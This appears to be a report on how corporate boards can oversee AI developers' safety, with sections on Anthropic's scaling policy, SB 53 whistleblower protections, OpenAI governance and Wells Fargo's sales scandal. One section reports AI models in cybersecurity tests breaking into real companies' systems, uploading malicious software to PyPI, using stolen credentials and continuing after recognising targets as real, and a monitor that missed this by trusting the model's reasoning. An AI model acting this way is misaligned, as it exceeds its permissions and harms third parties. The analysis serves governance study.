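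In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had gone back on its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments from AI companies worthless. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, complained that companies had abandoned promises to match new systems with adequate safeguards and were planning to release the systems even if this was "demonstrably unsafe". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

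Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, and Williams and Freund prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. But they worry that the company will be "grading its own homework", and that competitors will copy the retreat without the new reports.

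Their argument reasonably defends the company's candour, but it does not give directors the fixed point of comparison they need. A commitment to pause is not much of a limit if a company drops it when a pause becomes likely. The change also had little effect on the ratings. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. The reviewers credited the framework's detail and its outside reviews, and the institute averaged their grades without setting a weight for pause commitments.

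Other companies have made quieter changes. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework replaced a threshold of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with one of "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and said only that it "may" give some outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The researchers found no clear justification for either change, whereas Anthropic had explained its own at length.

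If a large developer materially changes its framework under SB 53, the law now requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A board could also require that the rules in force when testing of a model begins apply to that model until its release. This would make some difference at Anthropic, which lists four versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026, with another taking effect in July. A company could still weaken its standards, but management could not weaken them for a model after seeing an inconvenient test result.

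### Incident records, embedded evaluators and peers

Advocates of process oversight can reply that directors do not have to wait for an ideal standard. In the meantime, directors can study incidents, listen to external evaluators embedded in the company, and compare the company's practices with its peers'.

Incident records would be a sensible start, since aviation built its limits from them. A developer can record how often someone finds a filter switched off or an agent doing something unauthorised, and how long each problem lasted. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But a company that looks harder will find more incidents, so a rising count may mean that detection has improved.

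A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, that record would rule out only a risk above about 26% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk was below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the latest.

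Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has begun working with, could warn the board that a test was too easy, but they would be more persuasive if they had agreed rules to cite. A financial auditor who objects to a company's accounts can point to the rule the company broke, while an AI evaluator can usually offer only a professional opinion, which management may counter with its own.

Comparison with peers is the easiest of these methods for a generalist, and management can't easily call something impossible if a competitor has already promised to do it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best practice found at any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median score and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic's. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. An OpenAI director could ask why Microsoft's framework is subject to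 internal audit and OpenAI's is not. An Anthropic director could ask why the company has no standing committee of advisers like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

But every peer may be inadequate. In the twelve-developer study, no developer scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list, so there was no good example to copy. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ for preparing for the most extreme risks. A developer could have the best safeguards in the industry and still expose the public to a danger that no aircraft or nuclear regulator would allow.

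Peer comparison can also lower standards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors' models, and Anthropic's old footnote worked in a similar way. If companies measure themselves against each other and one lowers its standards, the rest have a reason to do the same. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic has also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. This could raise standards, but only to the level of the best competitor.

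A board that did not want to depend on its peers could set its own limit, such as refusing any release with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Generalists are entitled to choose that number, because it is a judgement about how much risk the company may impose on other people. They would then need specialists to estimate whether a model met the limit, and Anthropic's experience with its biological tests suggests that the specialists might not be able to.

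## How bad news reaches the board, and the warning signs it should act on

A board without a reliable outside standard relies heavily on employees who can see that something is wrong. The argument for process oversight depends on these employees speaking up and directors hearing them. But a serious concern can fail to reach the directors after an employee raises it, even when everyone is honest.

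### From a researcher to a director

Suppose a researcher is testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scores low. Three weeks before launch, the researcher finds that a software bug cut the model off from its search tool in a third of the runs, so the score may be misleading.

The team leader asks the researcher to repeat the test before they tell anyone else, which is sensible but takes a week. The head of safety, who has 30 other issues to report, writes that the biology tests had "some technical limitations". The chief executive assumes that the safety team is dealing with the problem. The staff who prepare the board's papers have two pages for safety and may leave the item out. The board may therefore never hear of the concern, or may hear of it a week late and without most of its detail, although nobody has lied.

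If each of these four layers passes on 80% of the serious concerns it receives, the share that reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The directors would miss more than half of the serious concerns even though each manager passed on most of them. If every layer passed on 90%, still only about 66% would reach the board.

A direct channel to the board would let more concerns reach it. If researchers took half of the stalled concerns straight to a director, the board would hear roughly 70% of all concerns. If they were afraid to use the channel and took only one in ten, it would hear roughly 47%. Researchers also need to know that a concern has stalled, and a manager who has quietly dropped it is unlikely to tell them.

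Managers have more reason to hold back a concern that would delay a launch than one that would take an afternoon to fix. If each of four layers of management passed on 90% of the concerns that were quick to fix but only 50% of those that would delay a launch, the board would hear about 66% of the first kind and 6% of the second. The directors would still receive plenty of bad news, so they could easily conclude that escalation was working.

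It is better to keep the layers of management between employees and the board, and add other routes for concerns that get stuck. Managers investigate concerns, fix most of them and reject false alarms. A board that received every doubt from thousands of employees would struggle to find the serious ones.

### Routes around management

The simplest addition is to give the head of safety direct access to the safety committee, with a regular place on its agenda and permission to call its chair between meetings. In the example, concerns then bypass the chief executive and the staff who prepare the papers, so 64% arrive instead of 41%. But the head of safety also filters what the committee hears, and reduced a broken test to "some technical limitations". The committee should sometimes hear from the researchers who ran the tests.

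Directors can also meet senior staff without the chief executive. This works best as a routine part of every board meeting, because everyone will take a special session as a sign that somebody has complained. Directors might ask each person which recent release they would have delayed, and why. The directors may not be able to judge the answers, but they can notice when the head of safety and the head of research disagree.

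Anonymous reporting is more useful to junior staff, who have less protection and rarely meet a director. But a report detailed enough to investigate can reveal who wrote it, for example if only five people knew about a bug. A good system lets the recipient ask the reporter questions without learning who they are.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly fear that their companies' strongest unreleased models are unsafe. If directors first learned of such fears from the press, they would have good reason to check whether any of these routes to the board worked.

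### Anthropic's reporting policy and California's law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a way for staff reports to reach the board. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

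Including unsubstantiated reports is a good rule because it lets directors see how many complaints managers have rejected and ask to read some of them. Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that a report omits something they know.

The policy has gaps. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's detailed reporting procedure covers only breaches of the scaling policy and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. The researcher with the faulty biology test might not be able to say which rule anyone had broken. Anthropic's March 2026 update helps a little by letting employees ask informally about possible breaches. But managers still decide whether a report is substantiated, and a quarterly update may reach the directors after the model is on sale. The policy also does not require the director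 who hears complaints about the officer to be independent of management.

California's SB 53 requires some of these protections. Under the text published by FindLaw, a large frontier developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law's safety rules. The company must tell the employee who made a report what it has done about it each month, so the employee can see if the concern has stalled and take it to the state's attorney general. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses.

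The company may not retaliate against these employees for a protected disclosure. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds these protections only partly successful. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger is large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although AI developers rely on both for safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.

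The institute also notes that employees may use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. The stricter standard is a problem when the evidence is ambiguous. The researcher in the example knows that the test was faulty, but does not know what a sound test would have found, let alone how many people the model might harm.

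Even a perfect reporting channel is useful only if the person receiving the report can assess it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the state office receiving a report must be able to understand it, test whether it is true and decide what to do. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. A board that receives the same reports every quarter also needs this ability, since a generalist director might read about a missing search tool without seeing why it mattered.

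### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Boards usually get most of their information from the chief executive, which is particularly awkward when the bad news is about the chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that his lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples. Former directors and executives gave some in 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

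Helen Toner, one of the directors, said no single event had caused the dismissal. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A starting point came when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns. Sutskever later sent the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to RTÉ, he had spent about a year gathering evidence. He took that long even though, as a director, he had none of the four layers in his way.

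Several witnesses described times when OpenAI's board or safety reviewers were bypassed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. According to Futurism, Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board.

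Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the internal safety board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. According to CryptoRank, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself posed no major risk, but that she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

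Altman denied being dishonest. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati testified that Altman had at times been deceptive, but that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever, another critic, signed a letter supporting Altman's return and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

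After Altman's return, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but, as OODAloop (2024) noted, not the report itself. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons but had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors, because Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose.

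WilmerHale's finding that safety worries did not prompt the dismissal is compatible with the extensive testimony about skipped reviews if the directors were worried mainly about what Altman was telling them, and less about how dangerous the models were. The public evidence is mixed on whether he meant to deceive them. There is stronger evidence that the board lacked a dependable second source. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

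Some remedies would have required no technical knowledge. The board could have insisted on advance notice of every major release and a signed record that the internal safety board had reviewed the model. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. He replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he said he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a board's responsibilities.

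### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who are leaving a company are often its most candid critics, since they no longer need a promotion. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity.

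Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to do so. He may have signed them without noticing those clauses. In that case, OpenAI's process failed to alert its chief executive to a term that could silence former safety staff. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promise.

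A director could have found the problem by asking for the standard exit agreement and reading it. The board should also know what departing staff receive in return for signing, because a company can buy silence without threatening anyone. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Anthropic goes further in one respect, promising in its scaling policy that no non-disparagement clause will prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause exists.

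### Warning signs a generalist can recognise

Directors can look for trouble themselves instead of waiting for someone to report it. The following signs are visible without technical training.

| Warning sign | Question to ask | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Someone overrides a safety recommendation without giving reasons | What did the specialists advise, and who decided otherwise? | The advice and the reasons for rejecting it, both dated before the release |
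| Tests end early before a launch | Which planned tests did staff shorten or skip? | The original test plan beside a log of completed work |
| A threshold moves as a model nears it | Would this model have crossed the old threshold? | Results under both versions, and the date on which staff first saw them |
| Exceptions keep recurring | How many are open, and how old is the oldest? | A list with an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each |
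| Safety staff leave | What could they not get done here? | Exit interviews by someone outside their management chain, and a comparison of promised and actual resources |
| Managers explain away a near miss | What would show that this explanation is wrong? | The original records, and a second opinion from people who did not run the work |
| Reports are always favourable | What was the worst result this quarter? | Early drafts, failed tests and written objections |

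Each of these signs is a reason for the board to ask a question. Any of them can have an innocent explanation, and few would meet the Delaware courts' demanding test for a red flag.

An override is the easiest warning sign to check. If a chief executive says the lawyers have cleared a model to skip review, a director can ask to see the lawyers' advice.

Missed test deadlines need more careful interpretation. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A director who noticed only the missed deadline might have told staff to hurry, which could have made the tests worse. Comparing the planned tests with the completed ones would have been more useful.

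In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anyone could see that the timing needed an explanation, but judging how much protection the company had given up would take a security specialist.

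Departures are an ambiguous warning sign because rival companies compete for the same people, so the reasons people leave matter more than how many leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 complaining that management had not given the team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024). Directors could have compared the promise with what the team received. OpenAI disbanded the team after he left, and later that year it dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. It offered members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work.

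Consistently favourable reports may mean that the company is doing well, or that someone is removing the bad news, as managers at Wells Fargo did when they kept the extent of a sales scandal from the bank's board. If directors ask for the worst result, managers are less likely to leave it out by accident. Managers could still lie, so directors should sometimes put the same question to the people who ran the tests.

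### Anthropic's models on the open internet

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Within two days it had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were attacking fictional companies to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Irregular, an outside testing partner, ran the test environment.

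Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems ran the software within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

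The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. Until the July search, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests were connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions either. No hotline or private session could have brought the incidents to the board sooner, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

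A board could still have found the weakness that made these incidents possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Staff had not properly checked that the environment was sealed, and they generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. A director could have asked who had last tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, and what would have stopped a model that succeeded. Boards in other industries already ask similar questions about locked doors and backup systems. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that familiar security fundamentals still decide the outcome in such cases.

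A director could also have followed up on signs of strain. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

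To its credit, management stopped the work without waiting for an incident and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But a board that heard about the freeze had reason to ask which other controls had fallen behind and to request a sample of the dismissed warnings. Doing so might have led it to the outside tests, which the company's security drive had missed.

Anthropic had also reported some similar behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had taken reckless steps to search for users' credentials. It would have taken unusual foresight to connect that report with a misconfigured test at an outside partner.

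Anthropic's incidents are an example of near misses that deserved a second look. In its first explanation, on 30 July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation, but reported in the same post that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on. A careful generalist could have noticed the tension between these claims, and also that the company was relying on the models' own statements about what they believed.

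It took specialists to find a better explanation. They restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July.

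Directors would also have needed help to judge the company's tests and monitors. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it tested new monitors on the incidents, one that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

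Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. A director can see that 30% is an improvement and still far from zero, but cannot tell whether it is low enough to give such a model more freedom.

A director could more easily have questioned the search itself, by asking in July which records it had left out. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth incident, which came to light in August as staff assembled records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

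METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to a wide range of records and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic's directors could ask METR to present its findings to them without management present. The directors would still need to understand the findings well enough to know what to ask next.

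## Wells Fargo's sales incentives and what its board missed

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, fired about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct, including opening accounts customers had not asked for. Its directors first learned that number from a settlement with regulators. The case is a good test of process oversight because anyone could understand the misconduct, and the bank had most of the controls governance advisers recommend.

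Much of the evidence comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. But the four directors who supervised them included Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director during the scandal, and Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee. In *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that the report largely ignored the board's role. The report is better evidence about the managers, whose emails it quotes at length, than about the directors.

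### Targets, rankings and fake accounts

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reviewed its own supervision of the bank in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). According to the review, one of the bank's main initiatives in 2006 was "Going for Gr-Eight", a plan to double the number of products per customer to eight.

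Carrie Tolstedt ran the division that contained the branches and was responsible for its sales goals, which rose almost every year. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The previous year's sales included many accounts that customers never used, so staff had to open even more of these to show growth.

Daily reports ranked managers by sales. Every January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the day's sales. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Staff who missed their goals risked a poor review, and witnesses said some lost their jobs. Turnover in the division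 reached 41% in the year to October 2012.

Some employees met the targets by opening accounts without asking the customer. Others moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as if the customer was using it. Some entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not call customers to ask about the service. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. In its case, the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2016) cited the bank's own analysis that employees had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised.

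Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations. These employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. They had reason to blame pressure, but other evidence supported their account. A board that had reviewed only the bonus plan could easily have missed the problem, because bonuses were modest and most of the pressure came from rankings, repeated phone calls and fear of dismissal. In 2010 Tolstedt had reassured OCC examiners that branch bonuses could not exceed 10% to 20% of cash pay.

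Account and allegation data are also evidence that the targets drove the misconduct. As the goals became harder to meet, the share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Quarterly allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Both measures improved after the bank eased its goals slightly and policed sales more closely. The bank paused part of its monitoring in late 2013, which may explain some of the early fall in allegations. But the share of funded accounts had started to recover before that pause, and it passed 95% by 2016.

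### What the directors heard, and when

Staff had identified the cause by 2004. That August, an internal investigator reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Cheating cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator recommended reducing or eliminating the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. The chief auditor and several managers received the report, but Shearman & Sterling found no evidence that anyone sent it higher.

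The directors and the OCC give different accounts of what the board knew before 2014. The directors said managers had never presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk. The board's audit committee had received papers mentioning "gaming" since at least 2002, but in long quarterly packages that also covered embezzlement, expense fraud and much else. The OCC found that regular reports to the board since 2005 had shown sales violations to be the largest source of ethics hotline cases and dismissals. Both accounts can be true. Nobody drew the directors' attention to the information in their papers, but a director who read them closely could have asked why sales violations kept ranking first.

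The Los Angeles Times reported on the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013. In February 2014 managers listed them among 19 noteworthy risks and rated the danger "High". Hernandez wanted to know whether pressure from the sales goals was causing bad behaviour. Tolstedt was due to address the risk committee that April, but she had jury duty, and the committee did not hear from her on the subject until a year later. Meanwhile, managers told the directors that things were improving and lowered the rating to "Medium" in February 2015. When Tolstedt finally appeared, she blamed individual employees and reported that 93% of branches had acceptable sales quality. Hernandez called the chief risk officer afterwards to say the presentation was unsatisfactory.

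Within a week the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, and the committee asked for a fuller account, including the total number of dismissals. The bank's investigators knew that 1,229 employees had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct in 2013, and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation described this as about 1% of the staff, but managers and lawyers deleted the percentage during a conference call. Nobody Shearman & Sterling interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had argued that the percentage was unreliable, and that Tolstedt had backed her.

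On 19 May 2015 the committee heard instead that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals, less than a tenth of the true total for those two years. Even that number shocked the directors, who left the meeting thinking the problem was mostly in Southern California. They did not receive accurate figures until a year later.

| Date | Who was told | Departures over sales misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230, from an investigation in 2013 and 2014 |
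| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| July 2016 | Audit committee | 483 in the first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | Whole board | About 5,300 since January 2011 |

The directors stopped trusting Tolstedt well before they had the right numbers, but they were slow to use their power over her pay and dismissal. In October 2015 many of them thought she was playing down the problem. In December Hernandez and Sanger told John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, that she could no longer lead the division. Stumpf had praised her to the board as the "best banker in America", and she stayed until the following July. In February 2016 several members of the board's pay committee objected when Stumpf asked them to treat her like the other senior executives, but they gave in when he persisted.

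The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, blamed the directors for more than believing bad reports. The Fed's head of supervision wrote to Sanger in *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company Board* (Gibson, 2018) that Sanger had known about the sales practices but did not appear to have started a serious inquiry or led the other directors in pressing managers for more information.

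### Why the controls did not help

Wells Fargo had a risk committee, divisional risk officers, an ethics hotline and internal auditors. The risk committee, in place since 2011, consisted of the chairs of the board's other committees. It had met 31 times by September 2016 and supported large increases in the central risk department's budget. By early 2016, more than 10,000 people at the bank were monitoring risk. But the committee still got its information about the branches mainly from the people who ran them.

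The risk officers were too close to the businesses they checked. Wells Fargo's managers told each other to "run it like you own it", and each division had its own risk staff. Russ Anderson reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, who could advise the division but not give it orders. When a regional head told Loughlin in 2012 that the sales goals were unrealistic, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Russ Anderson told the head of investigations that his reports made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". She also wanted to brief a management committee orally on the current state of the problem, because regulators could read the slides.

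The hotline did collect complaints, but human resources staff and lawyers mostly dealt with them one at a time, and nobody put them together to see how large the problem was. In January 2010 OCC examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints involving employees who gamed the incentive plans. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The OCC later found no sign that its examiners had looked for another explanation.

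Wells Fargo's internal auditors checked that the controls existed and operated, but not that they were effective, which should worry anyone who trusts process. In December 2013 they rated the bank's system for detecting sales violations "Effective" because it found violations, investigated them and led to dismissals. By that standard, a rising number of dismissals was reassuring. The auditors did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees were cheating. A year earlier they had concluded that the bonus plans were adequately balanced, mainly by reading the plans and without interviewing any bankers.

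The OCC's examiners made much the same mistake. The agency's own review found that they had concentrated "too heavily on bank processes versus what those processes were actually reporting". In January 2014, after the newspaper articles, the examiners told the bank that a high-level review had found nothing in its branch bonus programme that would encourage aggressive selling.

Stumpf knew that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's employees each year for sales violations. He took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and because the bank dismissed a new 1% every year, the problem was larger than any single year's figure suggested. A director with no knowledge of banking could have raised both objections if the figure had stayed in the presentation.

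### Penalties, lost pay and the limit on growth

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016), $100 million went to the bureau, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to Los Angeles. The bank also had to compensate its customers in full. Five days after the settlements, it announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, as critics inside the bank had been recommending for 12 years.

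The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million in executives' pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. These penalties may deter executives elsewhere, but they came too late to change how anyone at Wells Fargo had behaved. In February 2015, when cutting pay might have influenced managers, the heads of risk and human resources told the pay committee that no cuts were necessary. A year later they recommended cutting some managers' incentive pay by 1% to 3%.

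The directors lost less. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended opposing 12 of the 15 directors in April 2017, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, but shareholders re-elected them all. Shareholders also brought a derivative suit, and the Caremark duty applied because Wells Fargo is a Delaware corporation. In 2017 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because of the number of warnings the directors had allegedly ignored. Insurers paid the $240 million settlement, and no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

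The Federal Reserve imposed a more unusual penalty in February 2018, barring the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) also announced that the bank would replace four directors that year. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) required the board to submit a plan for overseeing senior managers, set up an independent risk department with its own reporting line to the directors, and pay for an outside review of the results. It also required reports detailed enough for the board to judge whether risk management was effective.

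The Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025, partly because Wells Fargo's board continued to accept poor work from management. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the board had let managers repeatedly send regulators materially deficient plans, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure*. The committee never adopted the report, but its Republican staff also concluded that the directors had failed to hold management accountable.

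The two directors who resigned were Elizabeth Duke, the board's chair, and James Quigley. Duke had been a governor of the Federal Reserve and had helped supervise the 2017 investigation. A lack of banking expertise therefore cannot explain why the board was still struggling three years after the scandal became public.

### Evidence for both sides

The case supports the claim that directors can oversee incentives without technical knowledge. Hernandez ran a company that supplies security guards, yet in 2014 he asked about sales goals, which were the cause of the problem. In May 2015 he saw a flaw in the bank's investigation. It had looked for employees who had made at least 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months, so it would have missed someone who had made 40. Other useful questions were just as simple, such as why a fifth of new accounts had almost no money in them,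 or why managers set goals they expected half the regions to miss.

The directors had a formal process for almost everything, but it did not protect the customers. They asked for information, received incomplete answers, complained, and waited for the next meeting. In May 2015, Hernandez could have called the head of internal investigations and learned that day how many employees had been dismissed. The directors could also have read 20 of the dismissed employees' statements, and they would have learned more about the sales goals from those than from another presentation by Tolstedt.

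Wells Fargo's experience therefore supports process oversight in which directors check what managers tell them by talking to employees and examining records, rather than only confirming that committees meet, auditors report and the hotline works. But this one famous failure cannot show how often ordinary controls fail, because banks whose controls stopped a similar problem early would have attracted much less attention.

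### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

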